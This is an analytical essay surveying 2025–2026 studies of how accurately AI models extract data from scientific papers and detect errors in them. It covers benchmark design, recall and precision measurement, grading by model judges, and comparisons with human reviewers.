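The hardest reading job is judging whether a paper is right, and benchmarks of general ability don't measure what that costs. A group at the University of Zurich has measured it directly. From January to April 2026, its Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or subsidy. The group couldn't afford to have skilled people review them all, so it wanted an automated verifier, meaning a model plus the software and instructions around it. It then needed to know whether it could trust the verifier.

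In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) first listed the errors that a verifier should catch, in what they call the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED). They expect to revise the list, so they number its versions, like those of the International Classification of Diseases. The September 2026 results use version 0.92.

In their example, a verifier checks a paper whose author claims to have downloaded a dataset from the US Census Bureau, run a particular kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each claim is either true or false. The data may have come from somewhere else, the regression may not be the one described, and the number may not match the output. A good verifier should catch any of these errors.

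Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's main test measures recall as the share of errors a verifier detects in a pool of papers with one known error each. They ran 80 configurations, which differ in the model and how they run it. They also tested 18 of these on papers with two errors, to see whether one error makes the other harder to find, and ran 10 repeatedly to see whether the results were stable. A verifier can raise problems that nobody knew about, so they measured precision by having an expert judge whether the findings were valid.

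The first reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 99%.

The cost of reaching a given recall fell even faster than Epoch AI's figures would suggest. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. No model could find half of them eighteen months earlier, so this roughly fits Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance. The price of finding 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months, which doesn't fit that finding, because even the first reasoning models could find more than 20%. Perhaps very small models had only just become good enough to find that many.

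Some of the best value came from ensembles, which combine the findings of several models. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built these largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Combining models helps if they miss different errors. If two models each find half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they find three-quarters. In practice, models tend to miss some of the same errors, so the gain is usually smaller, and the combined findings also include each model's false alarms.

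### How far does the 99% go?

Recall means little without precision for the same verifier, because a verifier that flagged every possible problem in every paper would have 100% recall and be useless. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it, but not on the newer model that reached 99% recall. The falling prices are also for a given level of recall, and they don't include the time someone spends on flags that turn out to be wrong.

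The 99% also applies only to papers with one known error, and recall drops when a paper contains several. That's a serious limit, because faulty papers often have more than one error. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist as reporting that the Zurich group ran a verifier over its own 1,000 papers and found errors in every one, and severe errors in 842. Some of these may be false alarms, but if the findings are even roughly right, the single-error test is easier than the job the group built the verifier for.

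In CRED, a verifier gets credit only for finding the kinds of errors on a list that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim is complete. The test also covers only policy evaluation, so the 99% may not hold for a proof in topology or a clinical trial.

The last problem is calibration. A verifier can attach a confidence score to each finding, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too unreliable to show when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, findings marked 95% would be correct 95% of the time, and a team could accept those and send only the doubtful ones to an expert. Until the scores are reliable enough for that, a cheaper verifier doesn't reduce the number of findings a person has to check.

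### What stays expensive

Cheaper tokens don't make access to papers cheaper. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman would still have lacked full texts with a model at a tenth of the price. A team needs permission to process subscription articles in bulk, which an ordinary library subscription doesn't always include, and it still has to convert the PDFs and check the results.

Writing a codebook takes expert time because someone has to decide what the questions mean. Mei and colleagues needed four rounds of coding and discussion before their human coders could start. A model can draft the questions and point out ambiguous wording, but it can't decide what the researchers want to count. This work takes the same amount of time for a thousand papers as for two million.

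Labelled data, meaning papers with known answers, can now cost more than the reading. At Kunilovskaya and colleagues' rate, a validation set of 125 papers, the size Mei and colleagues used, would cost about €19,000. That's roughly twice the Luna total for all of unarXive, and well over a hundred times the price of CatalystNeuro's pass over 10,000 papers. A researcher with a small budget will be tempted to skip validation because it's by far the largest expense. But a team that didn't use the labels when writing its prompts can reuse them to test next year's model.

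Planted errors are a cheaper kind of label for error detection, because a model can insert them and a program can do the scoring. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in 10 papers, and even there nobody checked every error carefully by hand. It's also unknown whether planted errors resemble the ones researchers make. If models are worst at the kinds of error that matter most, a high score on planted errors will overstate how well they detect errors. Planting errors doesn't help measure precision either, because an expert still has to decide whether each additional flag is a real problem that was already in the paper.

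*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that every reader who wants to verify a result has to reconstruct the argument for it, even though the author only had to work it out once. Readers who want to verify a published list of flagged papers likewise have to redo the checks, unless whoever checked the flags also publishes the reasons for each decision.

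Unlike the other costs, the cost of expert checking grows with the size of the corpus. If a model flagged 1% of the papers in unarXive and each flag took an hour to check, one person would need about eleven years to check them all.

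## How accurately do models extract facts from papers?

The more often a model records the wrong fact, the more expert checking its reading needs, and the error rate depends heavily on the question. Models usually find a study's country or the name of its software. They are much less reliable at matching a number to the right variables, or at sorting papers into categories that people also disagree about.

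### A year of human coding, repeated for $10

Reviewers spent most of 2024 extracting data from 536 papers that simulate how COVID-19 spreads from person to person. Two people coded each paper separately on 21 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) then gave the same papers and questions to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0, and each model's run cost less than $10.

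GPT-5.0 scored 85% against the human data on free-text questions, 84% on questions that allowed one choice and 66% on those that allowed several. Scores varied far more between individual questions than between these three types.

| Question about the paper | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it document the simulation with a standard protocol? | 98% | 98% |
| Is the simulation specific to one region? | 89% | 94% |
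| Can readers download the code? | 79% | 87% |
| Which existing simulation does it build on? | 69% | 72% |
| How did the authors evaluate the simulation? | 54% | 71% |
| What is the article's main purpose? | 73% | 70% |
| What are the authors' main disciplines? | 53% | 60% |
| What are their sub-disciplines? | 32% | 37% |

Most of the free-text questions here ask for a name or a link that the paper gives outright, so they may be easier than their format suggests. The questions about disciplines require the reader to infer each author's background from whatever the paper reveals.

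The marking is fairly generous. If the human data list calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation, and the model lists only two of them, it gets 67% for that answer. So a score of 66% on the multiple-choice questions is an average overlap, and the share of completely correct lists must be lower. On free-text questions, a model gets full marks when both it and the humans leave the answer blank, which raises scores on questions where most papers have nothing to name. Both models scored perfectly on whether the authors state the simulation's purpose, but the human answer was "yes" for all 536 papers, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes".

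GPT-5.0 improved most over GPT-4.1 in identifying evaluation methods, but it did slightly worse in identifying an article's main purpose. This is roughly what one would expect if a better model finds more of what is in a paper but still can't tell how the codebook's authors distinguished one purpose from another. Some errors may have arisen before the models received the papers. Cinar and colleagues uploaded PDFs directly, and they suspect that OpenAI's software lost some text from multi-column pages, tables and footnotes.

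OpenAI has replaced both models several times since. The results for newer models come from different papers and questions, so they can't show how much of the gap has closed.

### Keeping numbers attached to the right variables

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models on a harder task. Their 52 papers come from five fields and report statistical relationships, such as those between drought and plant growth or compassion and burnout. Together the papers contain 1,178 effect sizes (numbers, such as correlations, that measure the strength of a relationship), or about 23 per paper. To record an effect size properly, a model must also give the two variables it connects, the statistical method behind it and any conditions attached to it.

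One expert coded all the papers by hand and then checked every entry against the text. Tan and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 100. They tried two ways of presenting the papers. In one, the model received all 9 to 11 papers from a field in a single prompt. In the other, it read each paper in a separate call. These are GPT-5.4's scores:

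| What the model had to record | All papers together | One paper per call |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 86 | 93 |
| Sample size | 87 | 78 |
| Study population | 40 | 33 |
| All variables | 78 | 78 |
| Each variable with its unit | 56 | 66 |
| Pairs of related variables | 41 | 40 |
| Pair, method, conditions and effect size | 23 | 45 |

The scores for the study population are very low mostly because of how answers are worded. Under the standard marking, an answer can have more detail than the reference but not less, so "children" fails if the expert wrote "children aged 5–18 years". When Tan and colleagues also accepted less detailed answers, the five models' average on questions that combine population with sample size or country rose from 43 to 71.

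The same relaxation explains less of the low scores for linked variables and effect sizes. It raised the average on multi-part questions about variables from 43 to only 47, so most of those errors are real. A model can often list a paper's variables correctly and still connect them wrongly.

Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters, outscored the better-known GPT-5.4 on these multi-part questions, averaging 57 against 52 with one paper per call. All the models worked without search tools, code or a second round of checking, and Tan and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on what a fuller system might achieve. They didn't test the GPT-6 models.

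### One paper at a time, or all together?

The five models extracted complicated records more accurately when they read one paper per call. Their average score on multi-part questions about variables rose from 38 to 48, probably because they had fewer similar-looking numbers to confuse.

For single facts about a study, such as its country or sample size, the average score fell from 70 to 63. Most of that fall comes from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose score for sample size fell from 79 to 18. Without that model, the difference is about two points. MiniMax's scores also varied erratically when Tan and colleagues repeated the same test, so I wouldn't conclude much from the fall.

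Processing each paper in a separate call can also change whether a model lists too few items or too many. With all the papers in one prompt, Gemma 4's lists of methods and variables had 70% precision and 50% recall, so they were too short. With one paper per call, precision was 66% and recall was 71%, so the lists were slightly too long. A corpus-wide count could therefore switch from too low to too high even if the model and codebook stayed the same.

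A large corpus has to be split across prompts. Ten papers took up between 107,000 and 176,000 tokens, so ten thousand would not fit into one prompt.

### Adding up the facts

Tan and colleagues also asked the models for simple summary figures across the papers in each field, such as the average sample size or the number of different statistical methods. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. On average, the models got 39% of the figures right for countries and sample sizes, and 2.3% for methods and variables.

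Small errors in individual facts are enough to cause this. If a model gets each sample size right 80% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10), and one wrong entry changes the average. The median and the count of papers with more than 100 participants are less sensitive to errors. A wrong sample size changes the median only if it moves a paper past the middle of the list, and changes the count only if it crosses 100. With one paper per call, the models extracted the same sample sizes for all three questions, but they got the count right 55% of the time, the median 41% and the average 21%.

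The 2.3% figure may sound worse than it is, because exact marking counts slightly wrong and very wrong answers the same. A researcher who wants to know whether a field uses about 15 methods or about 50 doesn't need the exact number. The models also had to do the arithmetic themselves, whereas most research teams would use a program. That would prevent arithmetic mistakes but wouldn't correct wrong entries, whose effect on corpus-wide estimates is a separate problem.

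Models got 45% of the totals about countries and sample sizes right when all the papers were in one prompt, and 33% when they read the papers separately. The two methods did about equally well on the three questions about sample size. The difference came from the question of how many different countries appear in the papers, which models got right 68% of the time with the papers together and 16% with the papers apart. This may be because separate calls produce different names for the same country, so a team that reads papers separately should probably standardise the names before counting them.

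### Can a model beat a medical review team?

Medicine has many more tests of this kind, partly because its systematic reviews record which studies people included and what data they took from them. The test that attracted the most attention evaluated otto-SR, a system developed by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues. The project's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, lists GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction, which are both now old models.

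*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares the otto-SR system with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant papers and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones. The researchers found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. On 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the researchers. The screening test used the original reviews' final decisions as the reference standard. For the extraction test, blinded adjudicators first re-examined the original reviews' data, which is better than assuming the published data are right.

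Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 search results, in two days. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. An update also includes studies published after the original search, so the extra 50 weren't necessarily all oversights. The new data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

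Cao called this "superhuman performance" when presenting the work at a conference in May 2026. The revised abstract of the full study drops the phrase and adds that two people checked the extracted data before the new analyses, so the revised conclusions relied on human checking as well as the model.

Justin Clark of Bond University told Nature that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks of a review and left out tasks such as the search and the analysis, according to the extract in Price (2025), *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*. The revised study adds a third task, judging each trial's risk of bias. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated review system, points out that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as the judge and didn't report costs. Outsiders also can't easily check the figures because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, the developers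 hadn't released the tool to the public as of 2026.

The otto-SR system's lead over humans, 93.1% to 79.7%, depends a lot on which people it was compared with. Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria led a test inside six ongoing reviews, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, in which versions of Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it. Cinar and colleagues summarise the result as 91% accuracy with the model's help and 89% without it. If the people in the otto-SR test had also been 89% accurate, the system's lead would have been about four percentage points instead of thirteen. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data.

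High screening scores can also drop sharply on realistic data. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on abstracts from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 abstracts, the best precision was 93%. On 119,695 real search results, where irrelevant abstracts vastly outnumbered relevant ones, the best combinations of model and prompt had precision between 0.4% and 9.6%. Even at 9.6%, a person would have to discard about nine abstracts for every relevant one.

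The small number of relevant papers makes recall hard to estimate precisely. The five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* had between 20 and 70 eligible studies each. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of them from titles and abstracts, but in the smallest review one missed study lowers recall by five percentage points.

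Researchers who test these tools tend to view them favorably but not fully trust them. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) examined papers about using language models in systematic reviews. Of the 118 papers that gave a purely positive overall verdict, about half also reported that the model fell short of the reliability its role required.

### How extraction goes wrong

A single accuracy score combines errors with different causes and remedies. For example, a trial might assign 118 patients to a drug and 122 to a placebo. A table might show that cholesterol fell by 1.2 mmol/L in the drug group and 0.3 mmol/L in the placebo group, with a footnote that lists 11 dropouts.

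The model may leave something out. If it records the fall in cholesterol but misses the footnote, the omission lowers recall without making any recorded fact false. The research team can see where to look when an answer is blank, but not when an item is missing from a long list.

A model may also take a number from the wrong row or group, such as 0.3 for the drug. This error is easy to overlook because the number is in the paper, so a program that searches the text for it will find it. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common in papers with dozens of similar results.

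A wrong unit can do more damage. American laboratories usually report cholesterol in mg/dL, and 1.2 mmol/L is about 46 mg/dL. A model that records 1.2 mmol/L as "1.2 mg/dL" gets the digits right but makes the effect almost 39 times too small. GPT-5.4 scored 78 for listing variables, but only 66 when it also had to give their units.

Sometimes the model presents an inference as if the paper had reported it. For example, if a paper doesn't say where a trial took place but all its authors work in Lyon, the model might record "France". That may well be right, but it's still an error if the codebook allows only what the paper reports. Tan and colleagues' question about location explicitly ruled out inference, but Cinar and colleagues' questions about disciplines can hardly be answered without it.

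Invention is different because the answer has no basis in the paper. If the trial doesn't report a standard deviation and the model supplies 0.9, a reader who knows the field may find the number plausible. Tan and colleagues told the models to answer "not reported" when a paper gave no sample size. An option like that gives the model a truthful answer, and searching the text for the model's answers will catch many of the remaining inventions.

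Finally, the codebook question may be ambiguous. "What was the sample size?" could mean the 240 patients who joined the trial or the 229 who finished it. The answer 240 is wrong only if the codebook specifies the number who finished. Tan and colleagues avoided this by asking for the "final analytic sample size", but few questions are so easy to fix. When asked to identify the authors' sub-disciplines, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 gave the same answer only 49% of the time. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) notes that researchers usually treat the checklists for judging a study's quality as fixed, even though clearer wording might help people and models agree more often.

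### What does accuracy mean when people disagree?

In the COVID-19 review, the two human coders agreed with each other 74% of the time on average, and GPT-5.0 matched the final human data 82% of the time. These figures don't show that the model beat the coders, because they measure different things. When both coders agreed, their answer became the final one, and when they disagreed, at most one of them could match it. An average coder therefore matched the final data up to 87% of the time (74% plus half of the remaining 26%), compared with 82% for GPT-5.0.

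That comparison slightly favours the humans, because their answers helped determine the reference standard. If both made the same mistake, it counted as correct.

Errors in the reference standard also limit how high a good model can score. Suppose the human data are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no answers, the model is wrong on 5%, and the errors are unrelated. The two will match when both are right (85.5% of the time) and when both are wrong (0.5%), so a model that is 95% accurate will score 86%. A perfect model would score 90%, though a model that makes the same mistakes as the humans can score higher. Cinar and colleagues' two models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the human data on whether a simulation extends an existing one. The human answers to that question may contain errors, or both models may misread the papers in the same way.

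A model's measured recall can depend more on the reference standard than on the choice of model. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened titles and abstracts for a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. It kept every study that the human team included after reading the full text, for a recall of 100%. Its recall was between 58% and 100% when measured against the papers that people had kept at the title and abstract stage. People later rejected many of those papers, so recall against the included studies is more relevant to the finished review.

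Tan and colleagues' scores have two further sources of uncertainty. Only one person coded the papers, so we can't tell how often another expert would have disagreed. They also used a language model to decide whether each extracted item matched the reference. In a sample of 100 such decisions, two people agreed with each other 93% of the time, and when they agreed, the model matched their verdict 85% of the time. The comparisons between easy and hard questions are probably sound, but a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

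Chance agreement can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. *PARIS* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 seemed as accurate as people on some review tasks until the researchers corrected for chance agreement and for the imbalance between included and excluded papers.

For a question such as an article's main purpose, there may be no fact for the model to get right. Its score then measures how well it reproduces one team's conventions, which is useful to that team but a poor guide to how the model will do with another codebook. Reports would be more informative if they showed how often people agree on each question next to the model's score, since a score of 70% means something different when people agree 72% of the time than when they agree 98% of the time.

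Knowing which errors matter would also help. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* sets out a trial that will classify extraction errors as major, moderate or inconsequential, where a major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion. The trial will drop a tool if its proportion of major errors exceeds 3%. A tool that gets 96% of items right would fail if all its mistakes were major, while a less accurate one could meet the limit if most of its mistakes were harmless.

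## How well do models find mistakes in papers?

Researchers can check an extracted sample size by looking in the paper, but to score a search for mistakes they need papers whose mistakes they already know. Some tests use papers whose authors have admitted an error, and others use seemingly sound papers with errors planted in them. Admitted errors are real but scarce, and establishing exactly what went wrong takes a lot of work. Planted errors are easy to produce, but researchers have to decide how hard they should be to find.

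### Three tests from 2025

Son and colleagues built the SPOT benchmark from withdrawal notices on arXiv and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out flaws in published papers. They kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

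Those averages combine very different results for different kinds of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which had a much lower overall score, found 44% of the duplicated figures. Results also varied from one attempt to the next, so o3 found about 18% of all the errors in a single attempt but 38% in four.

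*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) also tested models on errors that authors had admitted. Its 245 test papers came from arXiv, where their authors had withdrawn them and identified the error in a note. A model could report up to five problems per paper, and it succeeded if one of them matched the note. o3 succeeded on 48% of the papers when it read PDFs and 51% when it read LaTeX source, at 6 to 8 cents a paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 65% of the PDFs.

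For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors into machine learning papers, each undermining a central claim of the paper. To remove easy errors, they tested whether the model that had written each error could find it in a fresh session, and discarded the error if it could. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed the filters. The benchmark contains 713 of the remaining errors, one per paper.

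GPT-5 did best here, identifying 39.1% of the errors when it could list ten suspect passages. Its top three passages included the error 19% of the time, and its first choice was right 9% of the time. The test's design partly explains the low scores. GPT-5 found 44% of the errors that Gemini had planted but only 31% of those it had planted itself, all of which it had already failed to find once.

### 27% for people, up to 99% for a model

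In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted results for 15 newer models on medRxiv, a site for medical preprints. The study extends a well-known experiment on human reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the experimenters added nine major and five minor errors to three papers that a journal had accepted, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers spotted 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. The papers reported randomised trials, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and the experimenters had removed the authors' names.

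Rust's team tested the models on those manuscripts and, in case the manuscripts had been in the training data, on randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, written for the Russian science site N+1, that the models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, against about 27% for people. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and GPT-6 Luna, which is cheap enough to read a very large corpus, found 86%.

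The 27% comes from people who reviewed the original manuscripts in 2008. Opus 5.5 scored 96% on those manuscripts and up to 99% on the newer papers, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish account of the study, so 96% is the fairer comparison. The human reviewers also didn't know that anyone had tampered with the papers, and a model told to look for methodological errors has an easier job than someone writing an ordinary review. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked for a review, but did better when asked for errors. Still, differences in instructions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27% and 96%.

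The larger gap in the evidence is about false alarms, because Гоменюк reports detection rates but not how many of the models' criticisms were wrong. This matters a lot for this set of errors, which includes biased allocation of patients to groups and problems with ethical approval, both of which are on any standard checklist for clinical trials. A reviewer that complained about allocation and ethics in every paper would score well on manuscripts with those faults but raise false alarms on all the others.

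Other studies compare models with people by judging the whole review instead of counting known errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two recent studies with conflicting results. In one, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews came from models, preferred the models' reviews on five of seven criteria.

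### Which mistakes do models miss?

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The team took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, all posted after the tested models' training data ended, and made three altered copies of each. Nearly every copy contained four errors, one of each type in the table below, ranging from subtle to blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the copies, including the team's own, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and fetches the papers an article cites.

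| Type of error (example) | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (reversing what a cited paper found) | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Numbers (percentages that add up to more than 100) | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics (a flipped sign) | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| General (an abstract that contradicts the paper) | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
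| All types | 61% | 81% | 71% | 77% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 come from a single call with a long list of instructions. Citation errors differ from other errors because the paper alone often doesn't contain the evidence. Skepthical's required check of the cited papers helped a great deal in astrophysics but not at all in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned much of the machine learning literature. Access alone wasn't enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to arXiv during the astrophysics test but never fetched a cited paper.

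Detailed instructions helped some systems much more than others. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's score to 37% and Claude Code's from 29% to 61%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' numbers when given the long prompt, but none when given the short one, although it had the same tools. The scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a team that writes its own prompt can't assume it will get the published result.

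In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that how a model reads a paper also affects how many errors it finds. They planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them when it read each paper in one go, and 72% with OpenAIReview, an open-source program that gives the model one passage at a time along with a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. The gain was largest for errors in prose. Detection of faulty reasoning rose from 37% to 68%, presumably because a bad argument often depends on something the paper established pages earlier.

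Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. In the first version of the psychology benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the planted errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. The benchmark became difficult only after its author, Paul Litvak, began deleting text as well as changing it. In the final version, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors. Seven were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One paper, for example, had lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, which a careful reader might want in order to rule out selective reporting. The altered paper contains no false sentence that a model could find by checking each claim in turn.

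Combining models helped here, as it had in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's tests. All the systems together caught 93 of the psychology errors, and the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran through OpenAIReview together found 83% of the errors in their test. Rerunning the same model helped less than it had in SPOT. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and caught no more errors.

### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

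Models have improved a great deal, but the rise from 21% in 2025 to 99% in 2026 exaggerates how much, because the scores come from different tests. The same release of o3 scored 21% on SPOT and about 50% on the withdrawn papers, even though both tests used errors that authors had admitted. Part of the difference is subject matter. Four fifths of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics, where o3 was strong, while SPOT contains many duplicated figures, which o3 couldn't detect. The rest probably comes from the way each test awarded points.

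| Test | Known errors per paper | What counted as a find |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | Usually one | The location matched, and GPT-4.1 agreed on the description |
| Withdrawn papers | One | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both saw a match |
| FLAWS | One | The wording overlapped, or the model that planted the error saw a match |
| Litvak's psychology papers | Ten | A language model saw a match |
| Astrophysics and machine learning papers | Usually four | Most of a panel of three models saw a match |
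| Rust's clinical trials | 14 in the original manuscripts | Two Claude models compared the review with a fixed answer key |

The evaluation of Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) shows how much a score can depend on the grading rules. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* examines 29 proof and equation errors from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. PAT, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26, or 90%. But PAT's developers replaced SPOT's strict grader with one that accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and a person then checked every grade. This seems fairer, but it means the 90% can't be compared with the original 21%.

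PAT also uses Google search in its last stage, to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. Zhang and Abernethy didn't give their models web access because a search might turn up the author's withdrawal note. There's no sign that PAT benefited from such notes, but the risk grows as a benchmark of retracted papers gets older.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. The reports o3 wrote on the withdrawn papers scored 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro alone judged them and 50% when o3 did. Gemini gave credit too readily in at least some cases. In one, a checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, the author's note mentioned an error in equation 13, and Gemini treated the two as very likely the same equation.

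In the Rust study, the winning model and both judges, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were Claude models. The judges weren't told which model had written each review, and the fixed answer key left less room for subjective judgement, but a judge may still recognise an error more easily when the phrasing resembles its own. Human checks are the obvious remedy. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with 253 verdicts on which two human annotators agreed, and found only seven differences. Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three companies, but had a person check the results for only one paper.

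A vague criticism is more likely to match an error when a paper contains 14 errors than when it contains one, but extra errors in a paper lowered recall in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's tests. Limits on the number of comments also matter. FLAWS allowed ten guesses and the withdrawn-paper test five, whereas GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments on each psychology paper.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A natural error that ends in a retraction has usually got past its authors, and often past reviewers, so the easy ones are already gone. Whoever plants an error decides how hard it is to find. Litvak made the errors harder because models found the first batch too easily, and Xi and colleagues discarded whatever the planting model could find. Rust's team kept the 14 error types from an experiment designed for human reviewers. Recall figures of 39% on FLAWS and 99% on clinical trials could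 both be accurate, and a researcher could still learn rather little from them about recall on the errors in an ordinary corpus.

### When the answer key is incomplete

Precision is harder to measure than recall, because a flag that isn't in the answer key may point to a real error that nobody had noticed.

SPOT treats its list of errors as complete, so any flag that isn't on the list counts as false. The published recall and precision imply that o3 raised roughly four flags per paper, while most of the papers had only one listed error. Even if it had found all 91 errors with that many flags, its precision under this rule would have been below 30%. Son and colleagues defend the rule with case studies in which experts reviewed some of the models' reports and found misunderstandings a student might have. They thought it highly unlikely that a model had flagged a genuine error missing from the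 list.

The withdrawn-paper test instead had the two model judges assess whether each reported problem was real. o3's precision was 30% when both judges had to agree, 37% when o3 alone judged and 55% when Gemini alone judged. Estimates of o3's precision therefore range from 6% to 55%. The tests used different papers, but much of the spread must come from how each test treated unlisted problems.

Newer models make it harder to defend SPOT's assumption that a flag is false unless it matches a known error. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on copies of their papers without planted errors. On the 15 machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt raised 131 flags. SPOT's rule would count all of them as false, but the automated judges rejected only 12 (9%) as clearly false. For most of the twelve systems, the judges rejected less than 10% of the flags as clearly false.

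Zubeldia and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it's a share of flags. The share of sound papers that a system flags would probably be much higher, given that GPT-5.5 raised almost nine flags per paper. Nobody can calculate that share from this test, because it isn't known which of the 30 papers are sound.

A flag that isn't clearly false may still be wrong. Some of the verdicts were "ambiguous", and the first step of the process set aside criticisms that were tentative or open to interpretation. The false-flag rate can also mislead when a prompt changes how many flags a model raises. The long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags on the machine learning papers from 12 to 9, but it cut the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

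Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them failed the checks in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. This is a problem for anyone using models to search for faulty proofs, a task models otherwise do well. The exact percentages call for some caution because Skepthical's own mathematics module did the checking. When Skepthical raises a mathematical flag, much the same software checks it, which may help explain why only 3% to 4% of its flags failed.

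Litvak didn't measure precision. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers and caught 71 planted errors, so its precision could be anywhere from 14%, if one comment matched each planted error and all the others were wrong, to 100%, if the others all pointed to real flaws in the original papers. Pooling comments from several configurations leaves more to check. The eleven configurations in Litvak's main results produced 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper, although many must be duplicates.

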